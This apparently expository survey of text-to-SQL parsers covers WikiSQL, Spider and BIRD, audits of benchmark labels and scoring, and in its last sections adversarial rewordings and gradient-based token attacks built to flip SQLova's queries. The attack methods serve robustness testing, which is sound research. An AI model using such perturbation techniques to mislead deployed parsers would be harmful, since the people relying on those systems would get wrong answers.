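where *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the network gave to the clause's *t*-th word. A positive reward makes all the words of the clause more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. A correct clause now earns +1 whatever the order of its conditions. But so does a wrong clause that happens to return the right result, so the reward has the same weakness as execution accuracy.

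| Parser | Logical form accuracy (%) | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing neural parser | 23.4 | 35.9 |
| Pointer network | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| Seq2SQL without reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 57.1 |
| Seq2SQL | 48.3 | 59.4 |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the output to words in the input, which added 17.4 points of execution accuracy. Separating the three parts of the query added 3.8 points, and reinforcement learning added 2.3.

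### SQLNet and the order of conditions

Xu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning had brought only a small gain, and that a better solution was to stop generating the conditions as a sequence. Their parser, SQLNet, starts from a fixed sketch of the query and only fills in its slots:

`SELECT AGG COLUMN WHERE COLUMN OP VALUE AND COLUMN OP VALUE ...`

To fill the `WHERE` columns, SQLNet judges each column of the table separately. In its simplest form, the probability that column *c* belongs in the clause, given question *Q*, is

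$$P(c \mid Q) = \sigma\left(u_c^{\top} E_c + u_q^{\top} E_{Q \mid c}\right)$$

*E*<sub>c</sub> represents the column's name, and *u*<sub>c</sub> and *u*<sub>q</sub> are learned weights. The function *σ* converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. *E*<sub>Q|c</sub> summarizes the question, giving more weight to the words relevant to this column, a technique that Xu and colleagues call column attention. In "Who is the player that wears number 42?", "number" matters most for the column "No." and "player" for the column "Player". Another component predicts the number of conditions, up to four, and SQLNet takes that many of the most probable columns. It then chooses an operator for each column and copies a value from the question. The columns form a set, so their order no longer matters.

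SQLNet reached an execution accuracy of 68.0% without reinforcement learning, 8.6 points above the published result for Seq2SQL. Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning added little, raising STAMP's execution accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.6%.

It is less clear that SQLNet did better because it solved the problem of order. At most about 31% of the queries have more than one condition, so order cannot affect the rest. When Xu and colleagues tested their own copy of Seq2SQL, ignoring the order of conditions raised the share of matching queries only from 50.8% to 51.6%. Order could still have a larger effect during training, where an arbitrary order might make learning harder. Replacing the sequence with a set raised accuracy on the `WHERE` clause by about six points, even when the scoring ignored order.

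But SQLNet also differs from Seq2SQL in choosing whole columns for the `WHERE` clause instead of writing out their names word by word. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that this change mattered more. They tested a simplified STAMP that still wrote the conditions in sequence but selected each column name as a unit. Its accuracy on the `WHERE` clause was 71.2%, compared with 62.1% for a pointer network that copied single words and 71.9% for SQLNet. The comparison with SQLNet is not exact, because Sun and colleagues used an earlier and slightly larger release of WikiSQL, but a parser could evidently make most of the gain while still writing the conditions in sequence.

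### SQLova's six slots

SQLova also uses a sketch and adds BERT, the pre-trained network that had already raised scores on SQuAD. Hwang and colleagues give BERT the question followed by all the column names as a single input. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What is the points of South Korea player?" and the table is about golfers. BERT can then interpret the words of the question and the column names in relation to each other. Six components use its output to fill the sketch's slots.

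| Slot | Correct choice in the example | Accuracy on the test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected column | Points | 96.8 |
| Aggregation | none | 90.6 |
| Number of conditions | 1 | 98.5 |
| Condition columns | Country | 94.3 |
| Operators | = | 97.3 |
| Values | South Korea | 95.4 |

Aggregation has the lowest accuracy of the six slots, partly because of faulty labels in the dataset. SQLova's execution accuracy with all six slots combined was 86.2%, which was higher than that of any earlier parser that didn't use the table's contents but below the human score. SQLova passed the human score when it used a method that runs unfinished queries on the table.

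### Discarding queries that return nothing

Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018) introduced this method a year earlier in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*. A parser normally keeps several candidate queries and returns the most probable one. With execution-guided decoding, it also runs the unfinished candidates on the table as it builds them. It first checks that the aggregation suits the selected column, because summing a column of names, for instance, causes an error. It then runs the query with each proposed condition. The parser drops any candidate that causes an error or returns nothing and moves on to the next most probable one.

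One question in WikiSQL is "How long did Joyce Jacobs portray her character?" A parser called Coarse2Fine searched for Joyce Jacobs in the "character" column. Jacobs is the actor, so the query returned nothing. With execution-guided decoding, the parser discarded this condition and correctly searched the "actor" column instead. The network and its interpretation of the question were the same as before, and the parser changed columns only because its first choice matched nothing in the table.

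This raised Coarse2Fine's execution accuracy from 78.4% to 83.8%. The share of its queries that failed or returned nothing fell from 10.7% to 0.01%, so about half of these queries became correct and the rest ran but gave a wrong answer. Most of the gain came from checking the conditions, without which accuracy was 80.2%. Leaving out the check on the aggregation made almost no difference. The same method raised SQLova's accuracy from 86.2% to 89.6%, and a copy of WikiSQL's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists later parsers at 92.2% and 92.5%.

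Wang and colleagues point out that people who write database queries also treat an empty result as a sign of a mistake. In ordinary use, however, an empty result may be correct, for example when someone asks which patients had a bad reaction to a drug and none did. WikiSQL has no such cases, because the program that generated its queries removed those with empty results. Execution-guided decoding therefore relies on a rule that always holds in the benchmark but not in real databases. It also gives the parser indirect access to the cells, which the task was supposed to withhold. The 3.4-point gain that took SQLova past the human score is evidence that the method is useful engineering, but not that the parser understands the questions better.

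### How much the format contributes

To measure the effect of the slots, Hwang and colleagues also tested BERT with a free decoder, which writes the query word by word from BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments. This model's logical form accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 80.7% for SQLova. Both scores ignore the order of conditions, so they are not strictly comparable with Seq2SQL's. The 24.3-point gap suggests that the slots help a great deal, and Hwang and colleagues use it to argue that attaching BERT to a general-purpose decoder is not enough.

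Other results in the same paper suggest that the slots themselves matter less than this.

| Parser | Logical form accuracy on the test set (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT with a free decoder | 56.4 |
| BERT with a pointer decoder | 79.8 |
| BERT with SQLova's six slots | 80.7 |
| BERT with a much simpler six-slot layer | 80.9 |
| Ordinary word vectors with SQLova's six slots | 64.6 |

The pointer decoder writes the query in sequence, as the free decoder does, but it can only choose from SQL keywords, column names and words in the question. It scored within one percentage point of SQLova. The free decoder was also weak. A more modern one, a Transformer, scored 70.5% on the development set, compared with 81.6% for SQLova. Most of the 24.3-point difference therefore comes from limiting what the parser can write and from the choice of decoder, rather than from dividing the query into six slots. Zhong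 and colleagues had found much the same with their first pointer network.

BERT also made a large difference. Replacing it with ordinary word vectors lowered SQLova's score by 16 points. But this weaker version still did better than BERT with the original unrestricted decoder, so on WikiSQL, tightly restricting the output could make up for a much poorer representation of the language.

### What the slot accuracies imply

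The six slot accuracies are all above 90%, but a query is correct only if every slot is. If errors in different slots were unrelated, the share of fully correct queries would be the product of the six accuracies:

$$0.968 \times 0.906 \times 0.985 \times 0.943 \times 0.973 \times 0.954 \approx 0.756$$

SQLova's actual logical form accuracy was 80.7%, about five points higher than if its slot errors had been unrelated. Its errors must therefore fall on the same questions more often than chance would predict. The six error rates add up to 27.1 wrong slots per 100 questions. Only 19.3 queries per 100 were wrong, so each wrong query had about 1.4 wrong slots on average. If the errors had been unrelated, 24.4 queries per 100 would have been wrong, with an average of about 1.1 wrong slots each.

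Some of this overlap follows from the design. If SQLova predicts one condition when there are two, it cannot get the set of condition columns right. If every error in the number of conditions also causes an error in the columns, the factor of 0.985 drops out of the product, which rises to 76.8%. This explains little more than one point of the gap. The value slot also depends on the column and operator SQLova has chosen, so an error in either can cause an error in the value.

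The remaining overlap probably comes from questions that are hard overall because they are ambiguous, unusually worded or have several conditions. Correlated errors do not show that SQLova forms a single interpretation of a question and derives all six slots from it, because a parser that matched words to columns would also make several errors at once on questions whose words matched the wrong column.

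### Understanding the question or matching its words

Yavuz, Gur and colleagues (2018), in *What It Takes to Achieve 100% Condition Accuracy on WikiSQL*, examined 100 questions from the development set to see what a parser would need to write the conditions. Fifty-nine contain the exact name of each condition's column close to its value. For example, "In what state was the electorate fowler?" requires the condition `electorate = fowler`, and the two words are side by side in the question. Another 16 questions paraphrase a column name, and 15 contain only a partial clue to it. Eleven require outside knowledge, such as knowing that the Amway Arena could host auditions. Yavuz and colleagues judged eight too ambiguous even for people. Some questions belong to more than one category.

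Matching words would therefore be enough for more than half of the conditions, though SQLNet was not especially good even at this. It wrote the correct conditions for 72.9% of the questions with exact matches and 80.0% of those with partial clues. A parser that mainly matched words should do better on the exact matches. But only 15 questions had partial clues, and many of the errors on exact matches came from copying the value badly, which has little to do with how SQLNet chose the column. For example, it wrote "the best direction award a musical" when the award category was "best direction of a musical".

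Yavuz and colleagues then built a parser that searches the table for columns containing an exact match for any run of words in the question, and uses a neural network to decide which of the matches are conditions. This parser got the whole `WHERE` clause right for up to 88.6% of questions, compared with about 70% for SQLNet. The network still had to choose between columns that contained the same value, but the parser did not need to fully interpret the question to achieve a high score.

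Some questions require more than matching words to column names. In an example from *Mention Extraction and Linking for SQL Query Generation* (2020), the question mentions the swimmer Josefin Lillhage but not the "Name" column, so a parser that sees only the headers has to infer the column from the value. SQLova's South Korea example is similar, because the word "country" does not occur in the question. BERT probably helps with such cases, since its training on general text gives it information that South Korea is a country. However, a rule that assigns countries to a "Country" column also relies on a surface cue. It resembles the heuristic Weissenborn and colleagues described for SQuAD, which also used the type of the answer.

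A high score may also partly reflect habits specific to the dataset. *TabSQLify* (2024), a method that prompts a language model to extract the relevant part of a table and then answer from it, scored 76.7% on WikiSQL, well below SQLova, although the language models of 2024 were generally much more capable than BERT. Unlike a prompted model, SQLova was trained on tens of thousands of WikiSQL queries and could learn when the labels use a count, even where a reader would not expect one. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies scored answers differently.

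A parser could produce `electorate = fowler` because it understands that Fowler is the electorate in question, or because it pairs a value with the nearest column name. Both methods produce the same query and get the same score, but their queries would differ if the question described the electorate in other words or the column had a different name.

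## Audits of labels, data splits and scoring in text-to-SQL

When a parser's query does not match the reference query, the reference may be wrong, or the parser's input may lack the information needed to answer the question. A query scored as correct may also have appeared in the training data, or it may be wrong but happen to return the right result. Several groups of researchers have therefore audited the benchmarks.

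### Wrong labels in WikiSQL

Hwang and colleagues examined the errors of their own parser, SQLova, on WikiSQL's development set. Without execution-guided decoding, SQLova's queries differed from the reference on 1,533 of the 8,421 questions. The researchers sorted a random sample of 100 of these mismatches by hand.

| What they found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The information given does not determine the query | 26 |
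| Reference query wrong, SQLova right | 41 |
| Reference query wrong, SQLova also wrong | 8 |
| Reference query right, SQLova wrong | 25 |

In 21 of the 26 unanswerable cases, the column names lacked information the parser needed. For example, one question asks for the score between Marseille and Manchester United, but the table's columns are named "Team" and "Opponent", which doesn't show which club belongs in which column. Three more questions had several valid queries, and one needed a nested query, which WikiSQL's format excludes. The last question, "What is the number of the player who went to Southern University?", was ambiguous because it could ask for the number he wore or for a count of players.

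The other 74 questions were answerable, but 49 of them had a wrong reference query, and in 45 of those the mistake was in the aggregation. For "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?", the reference query counts the matching cells and returns 1. SQLova returned the cell's content, 13.13, and was marked wrong. A program had chosen the count operation at random, and the crowdworker's paraphrase left it out.

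If SQLova was right in 41% of all the mismatches, about 629 of its 1,533 supposed errors were correct queries. Counting them as correct would raise its logical form accuracy on the 8,421 development set questions by 7.5 points, from 81.6% to about 89%. The 41% is quite uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 51% of the mismatches, which corresponds to a gain of 5.7 to 9.2 points.

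Hwang and colleagues also did not examine the queries that matched the reference, and some of those presumably matched a wrong one. A parser trained on WikiSQL could learn to add a count after "how many millions" because doing so matches the labels. Correcting every label would mark such queries wrong, so the net gain might be smaller than 7.5 points. The parser's developers also judged the cases themselves, though they published all 100 for others to check.

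### What the human baseline measured

The human score of 88.3% comes from the same paper. Hwang and colleagues had 246 crowdworkers answer 1,551 questions drawn at random from the test set. SQLova scored 86.8% on these questions, and 91.0% with execution-guided decoding.

The crowdworkers and SQLova did different tasks. The crowdworkers saw the whole table and, instead of writing SQL, copied a value from a cell, worked out a number, or reported that the table had no answer. They could find "South Korea" under "Country", whereas SQLova had to infer the column from its name, with only what execution-guided decoding revealed to help.

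The scoring also differed. Hwang and colleagues corrected wrong reference answers by hand when they scored the people, but do not mention doing the same for SQLova. If they did not, a crowdworker who answered 13.13 for "Buzzkill" got the point and SQLova did not. Both differences favour the people, so they cannot explain SQLova's lead of 2.7 points, or about 42 questions.

The crowdworkers' mistakes better explain SQLova's lead over them. Most resembled the parser's mistakes, such as reading from the wrong column, but one kind was specific to people. When a question joined more than two conditions with "and", they tended to apply only one, because "and" often means "or" in everyday speech. In WikiSQL all the conditions must hold, and SQLova had tens of thousands of training examples from which to learn this, so its lead comes partly from training on the dataset's conventions.

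### Queries that the parser has already seen

Every table in WikiSQL's test set is new to the parser, but most of the questions call for a form of query it has seen in training. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, showed how much this repetition can matter on smaller datasets, including Advising, their own collection of students' questions about university courses. Advising has 4,570 questions, but only 211 distinct queries once placeholders replace the names and numbers.

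The usual question-based split only ensures that no question-query pair appears in both training and test data. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" can be in the training set and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" in the test set, although their queries differ only in the course. A parser can answer the second question by recognising a known query and inserting the new course number.

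Finegan-Dollak and her co-authors proposed a query-based split. They replaced the names and numbers in every query with placeholders, grouped the queries that then matched, and put each group, with all its questions, into only one of the sets. The parser therefore has to write queries it has never seen. Someone who has learned to handle "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" should also manage "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?", and the split tests this ability.

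A baseline that cannot write new queries shows how far a parser can get without that ability. It stores the queries from the training set as templates with empty slots. For each question, a small neural network chooses a template and marks which words of the question belong in the slots. The baseline must score 0 on a query-based split, because the template it needs is never in the training set. The table compares it with a neural parser that writes the query word by word and can copy words from the question. Scores are the percentage of queries that match the reference.

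| Dataset | Template baseline, question-based split | Neural parser, question-based split | Neural parser, query-based split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (courses) | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (academic papers) | 52 | 59 | 5 |

On the question-based split, the baseline beat the neural parser on Advising and came within 14 points of it on every other dataset. A system can therefore score well on that split without being able to compose a query. The neural parser's errors suggest that it often worked much like the baseline. On the query-based split of Advising, 675 of the parser's 705 queries were copies of other queries in the dataset with different names filled in. On ATIS, it recombined parts of known queries more often, and about a third of its answers were right.

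Finegan-Dollak and colleagues still see value in the question-based split. It tests whether a parser recognises the same request in different words, which is hard, and may be all a user needs if the training data cover everything people ask. How far accuracy falls on the query-based split also depends on the data. On Academic, where every question begins with "return me" and adds conditions in a regular way, the neural parser dropped only from 81 to 74. The choice of split made little difference to another parser on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery annotated in a logical language instead of SQL. Questions that share one SQL query, such as "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest", can have different logical forms. The researchers suggest that these more varied forms teach a parser to combine parts. Near-copies may also remain on both sides of the split.

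They did not test parsers on WikiSQL but counted its patterns, which are queries stripped of table and column names as well as values. WikiSQL has 488 patterns across 80,654 questions, while ATIS has 751 across 5,280. More than half of WikiSQL follows one pattern, which selects a column where another column equals a value. A query-based split would do little to keep test patterns out of the training data, because nearly every WikiSQL query has its own combination of columns and would count as new. Testing a WikiSQL parser on unfamiliar forms of query would require a split by pattern.

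### Wrong queries that return the right result

Zhong and colleagues illustrated the weakness of execution accuracy in the Seq2SQL paper with a query about a Social Security number:

`SELECT COUNT(name) WHERE SSN = 123`

`SELECT COUNT(SSN) WHERE SSN = 123`

The first counts names and the second counts numbers. The paper notes that they give the same result if no two people with different names share a number. In standard SQL they agree even if people do share a number, unless a cell is blank, like the two counts in the York example.

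Counting the wrong column is almost harmless here, but other mistakes are not. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query for employees that omits the condition `Salary > 50000`. If every employee in the test database who meets the other conditions earns more than that, the query passes, even though it would return the wrong people on another company's data.

Ideally, a scorer would accept a query only if it returned the same result as the reference on every possible database. Write *g*(*w*) for the result of the reference query *g* on database *w*, and *q*(*w*) for the result of the parser's query. The two queries mean the same if

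$$q(w) = g(w) \quad \text{for every possible database } w$$

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximated equivalence by requiring agreement on a test suite, a small set of databases chosen to expose as many mistakes as possible. They built one test suite for each reference query in three steps.

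1. Make near misses. Suppose that the reference query selects names from a table of people where `age >= 34` and the name contains "Alice". A program changes one thing at a time. It replaces `>=` with `>`, 34 with 33 or "Alice" with "Bob", or drops a condition altogether.
2. Generate random databases that fit the schema. The program fills them with random values, but adds values from the query and close variants, such as 35 and "aAlicegg".
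3. Keep a database only if it gives different results for the reference and a near miss that no database kept so far has exposed. To expose the change from `>=` to `>`, for example, the database must contain an Alice who is exactly 34.

They applied this to Spider, a benchmark whose questions often require several tables. Each reference query had 94 near misses on average. The original databases failed to distinguish 5% of these from the reference. With 1,000 random databases for each schema, that fell to less than 1%, and most of the remaining near misses turned out to mean the same as the reference. The finished suites used 42 databases per query on average.

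Zhong, Yu and Klein then rescored 21 sets of queries that developers had submitted to Spider's leaderboard. Checking each query's results on only its original database had made the scores 6.5 points too high on average, and 9.0 points in the worst case. For the most complex queries, the average excess was 11.0 points and the largest was 17.6. Rescoring barely changed the order of the submissions over the whole development set, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order), but changed it more on the most complex queries, where the correlation was 0.82.

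Spider's official score at the time had the opposite fault. It compared the clauses of the parser's query with those of the reference query, and even after the researchers repaired a bug in it, it rejected correct queries on 2.6% of questions on average and 8.1% in the worst case. For instance, one parser found the latest date with `MAX`, while the reference sorted the dates and took the first. The researchers examined 100 queries that the official score rejected and the test suites accepted, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

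On WikiSQL the problem is much smaller because the queries are simple. The researchers checked roughly 200,000 predictions from eight parsers, including SQLova. Apart from queries that only reordered the conditions, the only correct ones that differed from the reference were those that counted a different column. The researchers therefore advise against using test suites on WikiSQL, since a reader may still want to know whether the parser counted the column the question named.

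The random databases in a test suite can break rules that any person would assume. In a table of basketball results, the winner column should always agree with the two scores, but a random database may record a win for the team with fewer points, and a sensible query then fails. The suite also uses the reference query as the standard, so running more databases does not correct a mistake in that query. One of Spider's reference queries selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, an empty range, so it returns nothing on any database.

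Single-database execution accuracy remains the dominant measure, according to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026).

### The 2026 audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Recent text-to-SQL systems are mostly agents built on language models, and their developers compare them on harder benchmarks than WikiSQL. In BIRD, human annotators wrote questions and queries for large databases from 37 domains, often adding a note of background knowledge. Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider, has much longer queries, written for the Snowflake database system. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) audits the labels of both.

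The audit began with a language-model agent, which tested each reference query by running trial queries on the database and wrote a report on any problem it found. Two of the researchers then independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, the researchers searched the same databases for more instances of recurring errors, and for BIRD they added the errors that experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier.

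They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). The table shows the types of error. Its percentages add up to more than 100 because some examples have several errors.

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev (% of faulty examples) | Spider 2.0-Snow (% of faulty examples) |
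|---|---|---|
| The query misreads the data or schema | 58 | 58 |
| The query does not match the question | 29 | 49 |
| The question is ambiguous | 30 | 24 |
| The annotator's background knowledge is wrong | 11 | 12 |

One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow query gives latitude and longitude in the wrong order, so it searches around the wrong place.

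An ambiguous question may have a reference query that fits one reasonable reading, so these rates do not mean that more than half of the reference answers are wrong. What counts as an error is also a matter of judgement. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter paper by the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow instead of 62.8%. Of the examples that the agent had passed, the researchers reviewed only those where they suspected a recurring error, so they may have missed some errors.

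To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu and their co-authors drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that they judged faulty. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes of background knowledge, and in six cases added rows to the database so that a wrong query could no longer pass. Then they ran 16 open-source agents on both versions. Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. Several moved by five places or more, including these six:

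| Agent | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the corrections. For 12 of the examples newly marked correct, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and in 11 of those CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. Several of the old references had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that makes SQL count each value once. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same omission as the annotators on two questions and lost credit for both after the correction.

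In 14 other examples that CHESS gained, however, the researchers had also rewritten the question or the background note. CHESS was answering a clearer question, so its earlier failure may have been real. How the researchers corrected the examples also affected the ranking. When they repaired only the reference queries and left the questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking after all corrections.

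With 100 examples, each answer changes an agent's score by one percentage point, so agents with similar scores can easily switch ranks. The agents' order before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with their order on the full development set, which suggests the sample was large enough to be informative. The correlation between the uncorrected and corrected orders was only 0.32, but with 16 agents the true relation could be anywhere from none to fairly strong. The audit is good evidence that label errors change the ranking, but weak evidence about which agent is best.

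Other researchers have found fewer errors in BIRD. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports correcting 412 examples in the development set, or 27%. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random examples by hand and found errors in 34%. They also built an automatic detector that compares the reference query with queries from several language models, and used its output to estimate error rates of about 37% for BIRD's development set and 27% for Spider's. An earlier audit that they cite found only 6.9% in BIRD. Jin and Zhu's team found fault with 48% of a random sample from the same set, so much of the disagreement must be about what counts as an error.

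The BIRD leaderboard lists a human score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students, which is hard to reconcile with any of the higher estimates of label error. If a third of the reference queries were faulty, people working independently should not have matched 93% of the results unless they shared the annotators' assumptions or answered questions with much cleaner labels.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that, at their estimated error rate, one system must outscore another by more than about five points on BIRD's development set to be reliably called better. The leading systems are one to three points apart. The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contains 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their sample. Adoption has also been slow. *Memo-SQL* (2026) still reports its main results on the original version, because earlier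 systems have no published scores on the new one.

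## Rewording the question while keeping its meaning

Rewording a question tests for oversensitivity, while adding a distractor tests mainly for overstability. Validity is harder to ensure with rewording. With a distractor, the tester only has to check that the added sentence doesn't answer the question. A reworded question must have exactly the same meaning as the original, because otherwise a system may be right to change its answer.

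### Rewriting rules and paraphrased SQuAD questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, looked for rewordings that change a system's answer and turned them into general rules. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* describes the method in four steps.

1. Take a question that the system answers correctly. Generate paraphrases until one of them changes the answer or their similarity to the original falls below a threshold.
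2. Compare each successful paraphrase with its original and extract candidate rules from the words or parts of speech that differ. One rule replaces "what" before a noun with "which", so "What city" becomes "Which city".
3. Discard the rules that change the meaning, and choose a set that affects as many questions as possible with little overlap.
4. Have a person select the rules that reveal real bugs.

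In tests on reading comprehension, questions about images and sentiment analysis, the rewording rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. Retraining on reworded examples greatly reduced the bugs without lowering accuracy. A rule is also easy to check, because a person can approve replacing "what" with "which" without inspecting every question the rule changes. But the fourfold difference is in the number of mistakes, and a rule can cause many mistakes simply by applying to many questions.

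Gan and Ng (2019) made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions, which *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) later used as tests. For the first set, a trained paraphrasing model slightly changed 1,062 questions. For the second, people rewrote 56 questions using words that appear near a confusing wrong answer in the passage. This reverses ADDSENT, which copies the question's words into a sentence with a wrong answer. The 2020 paper reports F1 scores of 88.6 on the light paraphrases and 73.9 on the adversarial ones when the test set is known in advance. The difference suggests that rewording hurts performance most when it brings the question's words closer to a wrong answer. However, the two sets contain different questions, and the second is so small that a single answer can change its F1 by almost two points.

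### Replacing one word of a question about a table

Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2020), in *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA*, asked whether the parsers that had outscored humans on WikiSQL understood the questions or had only learned statistical patterns. They attacked a version of SQLova that used the larger BERT and no execution-guided decoding. They counted a reworded question as valid if a person would translate it into the same SQL query as the original.

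They began with white-box attacks that replace a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Let *t* be the table's column names, *ŷ* the altered question, and *l* a correct label for one of the query's slots. The attacker tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{l} \log\big(1 - p(l \mid \hat{y}, t)\big)$$

A slot adds 2.30 to the sum if the parser gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but only 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. A low total therefore means the parser is less likely to produce the right query.

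Running the parser on every possible replacement would take too long. The attack instead uses a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the original question. It chooses the position *i* and the replacement that minimise

$$(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i - \mathbf{y}_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{y}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here **y**<sub>i</sub> is the vector of the original token and **ŷ**<sub>i</sub> is the vector of its replacement. The program calculates the gradient once and can then estimate the effect of any token in the vocabulary. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in a similar way for images.

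The unconstrained attack can choose any token, while kNN considers only the ten tokens whose vectors are closest to the original token's. CharSwap swaps or adds a character so that the parser no longer recognises the word. None of the three attacks may change the names and numbers needed for the query's conditions.

### Writing a new question from the query

Zhu, Zhou and Xia's own method, SAGE, generates a complete question from the reference query, such as `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999`, instead of editing an existing question. It has four main parts.

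The program replaces each value in the conditions, such as 1999, with a numbered placeholder in both the query and the question. The generator then only has to include the placeholder, not spell out a long name correctly. Placeholders raised the share of questions in which a basic version of the generator included every required value from 69.0% to 99.4%.

SAGE generates questions with two neural networks. One turns the query into a vector, and the other uses this vector to write the question word by word. SAGE draws the vector from a normal distribution that depends on the query, rather than using a fixed vector for each query. Training also keeps the overall distribution of these vectors close to a standard normal distribution. This makes the generator less likely to produce nonsense when it receives an unfamiliar query.

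**A similarity reward.** SIMILE, an automatic measure trained on paraphrases, scores how close a generated question is to the original. For a set *H* of candidate questions for query *x*, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{\hat{y} \in H} \big(1 - \text{SIMILE}(y, \hat{y})\big)\, \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\sum_{\hat{y}' \in H} p(\hat{y}' \mid x)}$$

If two equally likely candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 0.25. If the generator raises the first candidate's probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.16.

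**The parser's error.** The generator should also learn which wordings mislead SQLova. But it chooses one word at a time, and a gradient cannot pass through a choice between separate words. SAGE therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a smooth approximation:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

*π*<sub>i</sub> is the generator's original probability for word *i*, *g*<sub>i</sub> is random noise, and a smaller *τ* brings the result closer to a choice of one word. SQLova still receives a question made of real words, but the program uses the gradient of the smooth version to adjust the generator.

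The total loss is the generator's own training loss plus 0.8 times the similarity loss and 0.1 times the adversarial loss. The similarity and adversarial losses can conflict, because changing the question's meaning is an easy way to change the parser's query.

### From SUM to COUNT

The table lists the original question about wins, five rewordings of it, and the aggregation that SQLova chose for each. "Generator with similarity reward" is SAGE without the parser's error, and the two rows above it are simpler versions of the generator.

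| Method | Question | SQLova's aggregation | Annotators' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the sum of wins after 1999? | SUM | |
| kNN | What is the sum of wins after 1999 is | none | invalid |
| Basic generator | How many wins in the years after 1999? | SUM | valid |
| Generator with random vectors | What is the total wins for the year after 1999? | SUM | valid |
| Generator with similarity reward | What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999? | COUNT | valid |
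| SAGE | How many wins have a year later than 1999? | COUNT | valid |

Suppose the table has one row per season, with three wins in 2000 and five in 2001. `SUM(Wins)` returns 8, the number of games won, while `COUNT(Wins)` returns 2, the number of rows. A person who sees the 3 and the 5 will add them, even though SAGE's question is awkward because a win does not "have a year".

But SQLova is given only the table's column names. In a different table, each row might describe one win, with its opponent and year, and then `COUNT` would be the right choice. The word "sum" in the original question rules this out, but SAGE's version removes it and leaves "how many", which can mean either a sum or a count. The annotators judged whether the two questions had the same meaning given the table, so they may have resolved an ambiguity that the parser could not. WikiSQL's labels also make the mistake more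 likely, since some use a count where none belongs, as in the "Buzzkill" question.

But ambiguity can't explain every error. "What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999?" keeps the word "sum", and SQLova still chose `COUNT`. It correctly chose `SUM` when the basic generator asked "How many wins in the years after 1999?", so it was not just translating "how many" as a count. Both questions that produced `COUNT` say "later than", while those that produced `SUM` say "after". These are too few examples to establish a pattern, but the wording of a date condition should not affect whether a parser adds or counts.

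The kNN example has the opposite problem. The annotators rejected "What is the sum of wins after 1999 is" as a match for the original question, but most readers would probably ignore the extra "is" and add up the wins. By that standard, SQLova's failure to use `SUM` would be a real error that the validity score excludes.

### Flip rate and validity

Zhu and colleagues measured the flip rate on WikiSQL's test set. This measure includes any altered question that contains all the required values, even if its meaning has changed. Three annotators separately judged the validity of 100 questions from most of the methods. The last column is the product of the flip rate and the validity rate, which would equal the share of altered questions that are both valid and flipped if validity and flipping were unrelated.

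| Method | Queries flipped (%) | Questions judged valid (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained token change | 49.46 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| kNN token change | 23.80 | 64.0 | 15.2 |
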